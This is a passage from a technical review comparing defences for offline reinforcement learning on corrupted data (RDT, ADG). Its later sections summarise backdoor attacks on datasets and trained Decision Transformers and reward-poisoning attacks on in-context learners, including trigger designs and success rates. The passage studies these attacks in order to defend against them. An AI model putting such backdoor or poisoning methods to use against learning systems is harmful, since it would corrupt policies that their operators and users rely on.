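The usual rule could not find many errors at these settings. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of any distribution lying at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean is at most

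$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

For $k = 6$ that is 1 in 37, or 2.7%. With 30% of entries corrupted, a cut-off of six standard deviations would flag at most 9% of the corrupted entries, even if it flagged no clean ones.

This limit applies to the distribution used to compute the mean and spread. Replacing the largest outliers narrows the spread, so later passes could flag more, but only if the first pass flags some. If the correct labels have no error and the wrong 30% all have the same error, the wrong labels have a z-score of only 1.5, and a cut-off of 6 never flags any of them.

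The printed rule is looser when $\sigma$ is small. The table applies it with $\zeta = 6$.

| $\sigma$ of the prediction errors | Effective cut-off, in standard deviations | Largest share it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.7% |

Action errors could easily have a spread of 0.25 or less, because actions in these tasks are small numbers, so the printed rule may work reasonably well for actions.

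Rewards are harder to explain. Suppose the model predicts every true reward perfectly, at 4 per step, and random draws between −30 and 30 replace 30% of the recorded ones. The errors then average 4.6, with a standard deviation of 8.6. The usual rule would flag errors above 56 and the printed rule errors above about 450, but no error can exceed 34, so neither would flag anything. If the program first divided all rewards by 1,000, the usual rule would still flag nothing, while the printed rule would catch about five sixths of the corrupted rewards. The printed rule would therefore need retuning for each new reward scale.

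When Xu and colleagues varied $\zeta$ under random action corruption, RDT scored better with lower values on walker2d and kitchen-complete and with higher values on relocate, where its score improved markedly with $\zeta$ at 5 or more. Under the usual rule, values that high would replace no more than about 1 action in 26 at a time. Such a large gain from so few replacements would be surprising, which is weak evidence that the program used the looser printed rule. Checking the code that Xu and colleagues have released would show which rule it used.

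### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Correction trains a model on its own output. If the prediction is wrong, the replacement is wrong too. But because the replacement matches the prediction, RDT measures an error near zero, gives the replacement full Gaussian weight, and is unlikely to flag it again.

At a precision of 80 to 90%, between 100 and 200 of every 1,000 actions that RDT replaced were already correct. These are also the correct actions that the model predicted worst, such as a walking robot's recovery from a near-fall. Weighting reduces the influence of a rare recovery, but the weight can rise again if the model later learns to predict it. Correction permanently overwrites the recovery with the model's prediction, which might be an ordinary step.

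A repeated recording fault, such as the reversed hand actions described earlier, could do more damage. Correct labels then look like outliers, and changing them to match the rest would remove the only evidence of the fault.

Starting late prevents some of this, because predictions are poor early in training. But by epoch 50 the model may already have memorised some wrong labels, and its prediction errors on them are then too small for the test to detect. Waiting can therefore raise precision but reduce the number of wrong labels found.

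Reward correction can also miss an error at the last step of an episode. RDT predicts each reward from inputs that include the current return-to-go, which at the last step equals the last reward. If that reward has been corrupted to −20, the return-to-go is also −20, and a model that learns to copy its input will predict the corrupted value.

### Why RDT leaves states alone

The same procedure could in principle correct states. To test this, Xu and colleagues first trained a DT to predict states as well as actions, and its scores fell on Kitchen and Adroit. They then added correction at several thresholds, and performance still dropped.

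They suggest that one reason is the large number of dimensions in a state. Predicting states also means learning how the environment responds to actions, which is harder than imitating a policy, and the corrupted data make the predictions even worse. Errors in the predicted states then harm the policy.

A DT also predicts from earlier steps alone. If a robot's arm is at 10 degrees in one step and 14 degrees two steps later, the reading in between was probably near 12, but a DT has to predict it without the 14. A program that repairs a finished recording can use later steps as well, and ADG does so.

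### ADG's three stages

ADG, from Liu and colleagues, uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training such a model means mixing a sample $x^0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at one of many levels $k$:

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network learns to predict the noise, and removing the predicted noise bit by bit turns a noisy sample into a clean one. ADG's samples are slices of 11 consecutive steps, centered on the step under examination. A slice holds only states if only the states are suspect, and otherwise it also holds actions and rewards.

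The first stage trains a detector. An ordinary diffusion model would learn to reproduce the corrupted entries along with the correct ones. ADG avoids the low noise levels, where the two differ most. If errors have variance $\iota^2$, the noise in a wrong entry at level $k$ is larger than the noise in a correct one by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k},$$

measured as variance. With $\iota^2 = 1/3$, roughly the benchmark's setting in standardised units, the factor is 4 when $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.9, 1.33 when it is 0.5, and 1.04 when it is 0.1. Enough added noise makes correct and corrupted entries almost indistinguishable, so the corrupted ones can do little harm in training.

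Liu and colleagues use 100 levels and train the detector only on levels 30 and above. They have no clean slices to use as targets, so the detector starts from a slice at a higher level $k$ and estimates what it looked like at level 30:

$$\hat{x}^{30} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{30}}{\bar\alpha_k}}\,x^k - \frac{\bar\alpha_{30}-\bar\alpha_k}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{30}\,\bar\alpha_k\,(1-\bar\alpha_k)}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k).$$

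The loss is the squared distance between this estimate and the actual level-30 slice, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction. Liu and colleagues prove that if every level-30 slice were a clean slice plus the standard amount of noise, the best possible network would predict the noise as well as one trained on the clean slices.

In the second stage, the detector takes the slice centered on each recorded step and predicts the noise in that middle step. ADG sums the squares of the predicted noise, rescales the sums to scores between 0 and 1, and marks steps that score above 0.2 as corrupted. Clean and corrupted steps had clearly different scores in all nine simulated tasks.

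Unlike Xu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured how many corrupted steps the detector missed. On kitchen-complete and relocate with random state errors, a detector trained in the ordinary way found some errors at first, then began to overfit the corrupted data. Of the starting levels 15, 30 and 50, the detector missed the fewest corrupted steps at 30, and nearly all the steps it judged clean were clean. A lower starting level keeps more detail but exposes the detector to the errors, while a higher one hides both the detail and the errors.

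At the end of the second stage, ADG trains another diffusion model, the denoiser, on the steps that were not flagged. Flagged steps can still appear in the denoiser's training slices, but the loss excludes them. In the third stage, the denoiser processes each flagged step with its neighbours, and ADG replaces only the middle step of the slice. Any offline method can then train on the corrected dataset.

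Separate models for detection and repair worked better than one model trained for both. On walker2d, Liu and colleagues found that detection and repair improved greatly as the slice grew from zero to three neighbouring steps on each side, but changed little from three to seven. IQL's score closely followed the quality of the repair, while DT's depended on it less, probably because a DT already uses the surrounding steps to make up for errors.

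This arrangement reduces the risk of a model reinforcing its own mistakes, because the denoiser doesn't learn from the steps it will repair. But the denoiser still trains on errors that the detector misses, and it replaces correct steps that the detector flags.

### What ADG assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that a high enough starting level always brings the noised corrupted data as close as desired to noised clean data. This guarantee is limited, because at the highest levels both are nearly pure noise. They also assume, without proof, that training succeeds once the two are close enough. The theory gives no threshold for how close that is, and the starting level of 30 comes from experiment.

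The proof also assumes Gaussian errors of a fixed size, whereas the main tests use uniform and adversarial errors. ADG improved average scores with both types, and with Gaussian errors in a separate test, so it doesn't seem to depend on the exact shape of the noise.

The limit on the size of the benchmark's errors may matter more, because it prevents huge outliers. If the rescaling uses the smallest and largest scores, a single huge outlier could push all the other scores below 0.2. Scores grow with the square of the predicted noise, so one sensor spike ten times the usual error could raise the top score a hundredfold.

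The results also depend on the threshold. On walker2d, a threshold of 0.05 left the denoiser with too little data, and one of 0.5 let in too many errors. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 worked similarly well. Liu and colleagues used 0.2 throughout their main experiments.

ADG relies on neighbouring steps being consistent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss long-range patterns when rewards are rare or the dynamics are discontinuous. For example, a robot's speed changes abruptly when its foot strikes the ground, which could look like a recording error. Conversely, a delayed sensor or one that always reads too high makes every step in the slice wrong in the same way, so none stands out.

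On one GPU, ADG took 0.78 hours for walker2d. Liu and colleagues stress that this is less than the training time of any method they tested, but it is added to that time. A DT took 1.22 hours to train, so repairing the data first increases the total time by 64%.

### Deleting errors instead of repairing them

With a good detector, one could delete the corrupted steps instead of repairing them. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the MuJoCo tasks by training CQL, IQL, RIQL, DT and RDT on four datasets: clean data, data with random state errors, the same data with every corrupted sample removed, and data repaired by ADG.

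Deleting the corrupted data removed every error but didn't fully restore performance, especially with 10% of the data. DT and RDT failed on the filtered trajectories. Repairing the data instead brought scores close to those on clean data.

DT probably fails here because it trains on sequences with unmarked gaps, then acts in a simulator where every step follows directly from the last. With 30% of steps missing, 20 remaining steps span about 29 original ones, and a state may no longer be the result of the action before it.

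TD methods can use individual transitions, so gaps don't disrupt them, but they lose a lot of data. When 30% of states are wrong, only about 49% of transitions have two correct states. In the reduced halfcheetah data, that leaves fewer than 10,000 transitions.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used ADG's detector to filter the data for IQL and RIQL. Filtering didn't consistently help, and a stricter threshold of 0.1 was no better. They then used their knowledge of the true data to remove the remaining errors, but repair still gave better results, so a repaired step can be more useful than a missing one even if it is inexact.

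For a DT, a program could keep every step and mark the flagged states as missing instead of deleting or repairing them, which is close to the problem DeFog was designed for. The comparison didn't include this option, so DT's failure shows only the harm of cutting steps out and joining the rest.

ADG can also fill gaps that software has recorded as zeros. Liu and colleagues set 30% of actions to zero in the three MuJoCo datasets, which lowered the average score from 60.2 to 8.3. Repairing the data with ADG raised it to 36.5, recovering a little over half the loss.

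### How much repair improves the scores

The main tests cover the nine small datasets and the three full MuJoCo datasets. Errors affect either the states alone or the state, action and reward together in 30% of steps. Each cell gives the average score without ADG, then with it.

| Method | Random, states | Random, all elements | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
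| CQL | 10.6 to 15.4 | 0.9 to 10.2 | 12.2 to 14.0 | 0.8 to 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 to 37.4 | 19.0 to 34.0 | 32.2 to 37.9 | 33.6 to 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 to 40.2 | 22.9 to 37.0 | 31.1 to 39.4 | 27.5 to 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 to 58.3 | 32.7 to 41.0 | 46.2 to 60.4 | 47.8 to 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 to 57.8 | 51.8 to 55.7 | 51.3 to 57.6 | 41.7 to 49.3 |

Every average score rose. Under random state corruption, DT gained 13.3 points, RIQL 15.5 and RDT 5.9. DT and RDT finished level, so RDT's extra defences seem to add little once most of the state errors are gone. RDT also can't correct state corruption itself, so ADG is a natural complement to it.

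Liu and colleagues write that IQL and DT both beat their robust variants in nearly all scenarios when used with ADG. This is true of IQL's average scores in all four settings and of DT's in three. In the fourth, where random errors affected all the elements, DT with ADG averaged 41.0 and RDT without it averaged 51.8. RDT was ahead on nine of the twelve datasets, but its lead in the average comes entirely from Adroit, where it scored 87.3 to DT's 43.5.

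DT's low Adroit score is hard to explain. When only the states had been corrupted, DT scored 95.4 on the repaired Adroit data. IQL scored about the same on repaired Adroit data whether the errors had affected only the states (52.0) or everything (50.5), so the repaired data evidently still contain much of what a policy needs. Reward errors left after repair would distort DT's returns-to-go, but DT scored 83.8 on Adroit with random reward errors and no repair in Xu and colleagues' main experiment.

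ADG also lowered some individual scores, which the averages don't show. With random errors in all the elements, RDT scored lower with ADG on six of the twelve datasets, including hopper, where its score fell from 58.6 to 51.2. Some of these changes are well within the spread across seeds, which reached 20 points for hopper. Repair improves a method that already has its own defences less reliably than it improves plain DT or IQL.

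ADG appears to be the most recent published method that repairs the dataset. Later work has mostly left the corrupted entries in place. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* changes the optimiser, and He and colleagues use inverse probability weighting to make exploration less erratic when a policy continues to learn online. Both could in principle train on data that ADG has repaired.

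## The three defences combined, under random errors and deliberate attack

Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) combines embedding dropout, Gaussian weights and data correction, and also trains the model to predict rewards. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, with random errors in nine small datasets, RDT averaged 57.8 and plain DT 45.1. RDT beat DT in all 27 combinations of dataset and corrupted element, and had the best score of any method in 24. In the other three, CQL did better on halfcheetah with wrong states or wrong rewards, and RIQL on kitchen-mixed with wrong rewards. Each cell in the table gives DT's score first and RDT's second.

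| Datasets | Wrong states | Wrong actions | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 20.1 / 23.1 | 19.3 / 29.5 | 24.2 / 31.5 |
| Kitchen | 33.3 / 43.8 | 23.1 / 43.1 | 44.6 / 54.9 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 84.7 / 93.9 | 73.2 / 96.5 | 83.8 / 104.1 |
| Average | 46.0 / 53.6 | 38.5 / 56.3 | 50.9 / 63.5 |

RDT's gain is largest with wrong actions, because a plain DT has no protection against bad labels. It is smallest with wrong states, which RDT can't correct. On halfcheetah, RDT raised the score from 3.6 to 20.4 with wrong actions, but only from 6.3 to 8.3 with wrong states.

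Most of RDT's 7.6-point lead with wrong states seems to come from resistance to errors rather than from learning better in general. After Liu and colleagues used ADG to repair random state errors, leaving the data nearly clean, DT averaged 58.4 on these nine datasets and RDT 58.7. This comparison is only a rough check. RDT scored 63.5 with wrong rewards, so 58.7 probably understates what it can do with clean data.

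On the full MuJoCo datasets, RDT averaged 53.3, DT 48.9 and RIQL 47.0. When the actions were corrupted, RDT's lead over DT shrank from 10.2 points on the reduced data to 1.6 on the full data, and RIQL beat both. A large dataset has enough correct examples to cancel many random action errors, so a defence against bad labels helps less.

The NeoRL datasets show a similar pattern across elements. In the trading simulator, RDT earned 2% more than DT with wrong states, 28% more with wrong actions and 33% more with wrong rewards. The average gain calculated from the published scores is about 20%, but Xu and colleagues report 12.13% in their text. In the energy storage task, RDT beat DT by 5% and DeFog by less than 1%, although DeFog has none of RDT's defences against bad labels.

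### Predicting rewards as well as actions

At each step, RDT learns to predict the reward as well as the recorded action. It predicts the reward from the history, the current return-to-go, the current state and the action just taken. The policy doesn't use the reward predictions when it acts, but the same network predicts both actions and rewards, so training on a correct reward can still improve the network when the action label is wrong. Xu and colleagues chose to predict rewards rather than returns-to-go because a return also depends on later actions.

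Chen and colleagues had found that extra predictions helped little on clean data. But when states or actions contained random errors, a DT that also predicted rewards scored higher than a plain DT on some tasks. It performed poorly when the errors were in the rewards, because it was then trained to predict wrong values.

The size of the reward errors probably made this worse. Suppose a robot earns 4 per step and random draws between −30 and 30 replace 30% of its recorded rewards. A model that predicted every true reward exactly would still have an average squared error of about 95 on the recorded ones. A halfcheetah action has six dimensions, each between −1 and 1, so its squared error can't exceed 24 and is usually far smaller. Unless the program rescales the rewards, their noise would dominate the training of a network meant to learn actions.

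Gaussian weighting removes most of this problem because it gives almost no weight to most of the random rewards. Xu and colleagues turned off the reward weights for Adroit when only states or actions contained errors, since every reward label was then correct.

### Which defence contributes most

Xu and colleagues tested the defences separately on walker2d, kitchen-complete and relocate by adding dropout, weighting or correction to a DT that predicts rewards. Each defence helped, and weighting appeared to help most, especially when the rewards were wrong, but none matched the full RDT alone. They also removed one defence at a time from RDT and again found that the best results need all three.

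Under reward corruption, part of the gain from weighting comes from undoing damage that reward prediction had caused. The starting model in that test was already worse than a plain DT because it was learning from wrong reward labels. Testing a plain DT with Gaussian weights on its actions would show how much weighting adds beyond that, but the published ablations always start from the reward-predicting model. Behaviour cloning, which has no reward labels, gained only 1.2 points from weighting when the rewards were wrong.

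The tests also can't measure what correction contributes when only states are corrupted, because RDT corrects nothing in that case. They cover one dataset from each group of tasks, with results in charts rather than tables, so the ranking of the defences is better supported than the size of any one effect.

### Higher rates and larger errors

Xu and colleagues varied the corruption rate on walker2d from 0 to 50% and the corruption scale from 0 to 2. They report that RDT outperformed the other methods throughout, but its performance declined when a high share of states was corrupted. They attribute the decline to the growing difference between the corrupted training states and the clean ones in the simulator.

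In the earlier example of an action proportional to one sensor reading, the fitted line had 91% of the correct slope at the usual settings. Raising the rate from 30% to 50% lowers that to 86%, while doubling the scale at a 30% rate lowers it to 71%. Doubling the scale has the larger effect because the variance of the noise grows with the square of its size, so a few large errors can do more harm than many moderate ones.

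The tested rates include zero, so RDT apparently led on walker2d even without corruption. The results on repaired data only partly agree. DT scored 34.0 and RDT 20.5 on the reduced walker2d dataset, while RDT led by 66.4 to 55.1 on the full dataset. Whether RDT's defences lower its scores on clean data probably depends on the dataset and the settings.

### Training time and the choice of settings

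RDT takes only slightly longer to train than DT. On walker2d, it took 1.28 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.22 for DT, 4.14 for RIQL, 6.17 for UWMSG and 9.39 for CQL. RDT trains faster than the TD methods mainly because it uses fewer updates. Each update takes about three times as long as one of RIQL's, but RDT uses a tenth as many.

Choosing the settings may take more work. Xu and colleagues searched for the best dropout rate, weighting strengths and correction threshold for each group of tasks and each corrupted element. They argue that this takes less tuning than earlier methods because they did not tune separately for each dataset. They used almost the same values for adversarial errors, which is some evidence that the settings don't depend closely on the type of noise.

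But the settings for both weighting and correction depend on which element is wrong. To choose them, an engineer needs to know something specific, such as that one sensor was failing, and not just that a log looks unreliable.

The published list also has no settings for data with errors in every element, which may be the most realistic case. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the candidate settings in their search. If they used scores from the simulator, a user with only corrupted data and no safe way to test policies couldn't repeat the procedure.

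The published version of the paper lists a dropout rate of 0.2 for the reduced MuJoCo data and 0.1 for Kitchen and Adroit, regardless of which element is corrupted. The first version listed no dropout for Kitchen with corrupted rewards. If the test-time noise experiments used the published rates, dropout may have contributed to RDT's stability in them.

### Adversarial errors in one element

With adversarial errors, RDT averaged 54.3, DT 41.7 and RIQL 30.1. These averages are close to those for random errors, but the results differ greatly between elements.

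| Corrupted element | DT, random | DT, adversarial | RDT, random | RDT, adversarial | RIQL, random | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 46.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| Actions | 38.5 | 22.1 | 56.3 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 19.2 |
| Rewards | 50.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 34.7 | 39.2 |

Only the attack on actions was clearly worse than random noise. Plain DT's average score fell to 22.1. On Kitchen it lost almost all of its supposed robustness, scoring 5.4 compared with 23.1 under random action errors. RDT averaged 45.3, more than twice DT's score, and scored 34.0 on Kitchen. On kitchen-mixed, RDT scored 45.9 and DT scored 2.8.

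RDT recovers more performance than the small gain from weighting in behaviour cloning might suggest. This may be because history and returns help RDT predict the correct labels more accurately, which makes the wrong ones easier to detect.

Surprisingly, DT, RDT, RIQL and behaviour cloning all scored higher with adversarial state errors than with random ones. States with low values under an IQL agent's value function are evidently not especially harmful to train on, even for RIQL, which is based on IQL. The adversarial shifts may point in similar directions in similar states, which would make them easier for a model to compensate for than independent noise.

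These results can't establish a worst case for a sequence model. A value function doesn't take history as input, so an attack computed against one can't be optimised to make a DT's history misleading. RDT's score of 56.0 with adversarial state errors shows that it tolerates one particular set of altered states, which seem milder than random ones.

### Errors in every element at once

Xu and colleagues also corrupted 30% of the states, actions and rewards together, with random errors in one test and adversarial errors in another. RDT did better than the other methods on every group of tasks. On Kitchen and Adroit with adversarial errors, it scored about twice as high as DT and RIQL.

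Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the ADG paper. With random errors in every element, RDT again led DT, by 51.8 to 32.7, but with adversarial errors, DT led this time, by 47.8 to 41.7. Their averages also include the full MuJoCo data. Each cell gives DT's score first and RDT's second, before any repair.

| Datasets | Random errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, all the data | 44.0 / 45.3 | 48.6 / 52.5 |
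| MuJoCo, 10% of the data | 19.1 / 25.9 | 27.1 / 22.6 |
| Kitchen | 35.9 / 48.5 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Adroit, 1% of the data | 32.0 / 87.3 | 75.4 / 51.7 |

About two thirds of DT's lead under adversarial errors comes from the relocate task, where DT scored 54.5 and RDT 4.7. That gap is far larger than the spread across seeds. Without relocate, DT would lead by 47.1 to 45.1, close to a tie. Even a tie would contradict the first paper, which reported that RDT was about twice as good as DT on Kitchen and Adroit.

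Unfamiliarity with RDT is an unlikely explanation, because the two papers share three authors. The attacks, however, seem to differ in strength. DT scored 40.0 on Kitchen when Liu and colleagues attacked every element, but only 5.4 when Xu and colleagues attacked the actions alone. Corrupting more elements shouldn't raise the score, so the corrupted actions in the ADG experiments were probably less harmful.

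There are two plausible reasons. First, Liu and colleagues searched for the harmful state and action jointly. Such a search can lower the estimated value mainly by changing the state, which would leave the action closer to the original. Second, they put all the errors in the same 30% of steps, so every wrong action is paired with a wrong state. A DT that can recognise the altered states could learn to produce the wrong actions only in those states, which never occur in the simulator. If Xu and colleagues drew the steps separately for each element, most of their wrong actions would be paired with correct states, which are the kind a policy has to act in at test time.

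A weaker attack would explain DT's good score but not RDT's collapse on relocate. Missing information can't explain the collapse either, because the relocate data repaired by ADG contained enough for DT to score 67.7, while RDT still scored only 6.8. RDT's own training seems to have gone wrong. With strong weighting, training that starts badly can settle on the wrong group of labels, and correction then writes the mistake into the dataset. Either problem could arise if the settings suited a different kind of error, but neither paper lists settings for RDT on data with errors in every element.

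DT's low score on Adroit with random errors in every element remains just as puzzling, and 73% of RDT's lead in that test comes from Adroit. Much of the comparison in both tests therefore depends on three datasets. It seems that RDT usually beats DT when one known element contains errors, but its advantage is much less certain when every element may contain them.

### Backdoors in datasets and in trained models

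Unlike the attacks described so far, which are meant to make a policy worse in general, a backdoor attack is meant to leave it working normally until the attacker shows it a particular signal, called a trigger. Ordinary testing may therefore not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one in a dataset before training or in a model afterwards, and checking the data can help only if the backdoor is in the dataset.

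In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied the first case. They altered 10% of the records in datasets for three simulated robots and a driving task, then trained nine offline methods on each, including CQL, IQL and behaviour cloning. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, returns fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. All nine methods were vulnerable. Further training on clean data barely helped, and two standard detection methods found few of the altered records.

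None of these methods was a sequence model, but the behaviour cloning result is relevant to a DT. On hopper, the cloned policy's return fell from 3,544 to 699 when the trigger appeared. Cloning ignores rewards, so the policy must have learned the backdoor entirely from the recorded states and actions, which a DT also copies.

In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested backdoor attacks directly on DTs and two related sequence models. Changing the reward attached to the malicious action during backdoor training hardly affected the attack's success or the model's normal performance. They explain that such models are trained to fit recorded actions, not to maximise reward. Attacks that tied a trigger to a chosen action worked, but their success depended heavily on the action and the trigger.

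This agrees with how a plain DT trains, since a wrong reward changes only its inputs. Wrong rewards may still do harm, because a DT needs rewards to distinguish good episodes from bad ones. The result also may not apply to RDT, which uses rewards as labels as well as inputs. Predicting rewards may give an attacker a way to corrupt the model that doesn't exist in a plain DT, but Dai and colleagues didn't test RDT.

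Their own attack belongs to the second case, since it modifies a DT that someone has already trained, using trajectories equal to about 0.3% of the data. Across six tasks, the altered DTs produced the attacker's chosen action in 71% of attempts and kept about 85% of their normal performance. Success ranged from 30% on the AntMaze navigation task to 100% on halfcheetah. A clean training set doesn't protect against this attack, because the risk comes from using a model that someone else supplied.

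Dai and colleagues also applied *BAFFLE* to DTs. It succeeded in 43% of attempts, though in 95% on Kitchen, and the models kept 72% of their normal performance. Altering the dataset can therefore plant a backdoor in a DT, but less reliably and less discreetly than the newer attack. The comparison somewhat favours the newer attack, because it counts how often the model outputs one exact action, whereas Gong and colleagues designed *BAFFLE* to lower the return.

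In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) returned to attacks on the dataset and halved the share of altered records to 5%. They chose records with large TD errors because they expected these to influence value learning most. On walker2d, a CQL agent's return fell from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but only to 2,972 when the records were chosen at random. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, the targeted attack left the return at 3,166.

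The difference between 452 and 2,972 shows how much can depend on which records an attacker alters. The corruption benchmark always picks them at random, which is another reason not to treat its adversarial scores as a worst case. But Zhao and colleagues tested only three value-based methods, CQL, IQL and BCQ. A DT is trained without TD errors, so the records that matter most to CQL may not matter most to a DT.

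None of the three backdoor studies tested RDT's defences. Gaussian weighting may offer little protection. A backdoor links a recognisable signal to a consistent action, so a model can learn to predict the poisoned labels accurately, and they then get full weight. Embedding dropout might make it harder for the model to rely on a small trigger, but that is speculation. The studies' results conflict on further training on clean data, which Dai and colleagues found the most effective of the defences they tried.

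### Poisoned rewards while a model is learning

Rewards can matter more to a transformer that keeps learning after training. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the model's parameters fixed, and the model adapts to a new task by reading a record of its own recent actions and their rewards. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), for example, trains on many tasks to predict the best action from such a record. An attacker who falsifies rewards at test time can therefore mislead this adaptation, even if the training data was perfect.

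Suppose a model must choose between two slot machines, one that always pays 0.8 and one that always pays 0.5. If an attacker makes half of the first machine's payments look like 0, its average appears to be 0.4, and a model that compares averages will switch to the worse machine. A better model might detect that the first machine's payments fall into two groups, a possible sign of tampering.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) trains a DPT to cope with falsified rewards, using a method called AT-DPT. In each round, the model acts in a set of tasks while a separate attacker for each task falsifies some of the rewards. The attackers learn to lower the model's true reward, with a penalty for changing the rewards too much, and the model learns to predict the best action from the falsified record. On problems like the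 slot machines, AT-DPT did significantly better than standard algorithms, including ones designed for corrupted rewards. The benefit carried over to attackers that adapt to the model's behaviour and to tasks with several states.

A plain DT doesn't learn from rewards in this way, but they still affect it at test time, because the program subtracts each reward from the target return. If an attacker changed a reward of 4 to −4, the target would rise by 4 instead of falling by 4. After ten such steps, it would be 80 too high. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its simulator always reports true rewards.

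Training against attackers would be hard to apply to a corrupted dataset. Sasnauskas and colleagues use clean training environments, and an oracle supplies the best action for every training example. They suggest that recorded trajectories with simulated attacks could replace the environments, but the method would still need optimal or nearly optimal actions as labels, which a corrupted dataset lacks.
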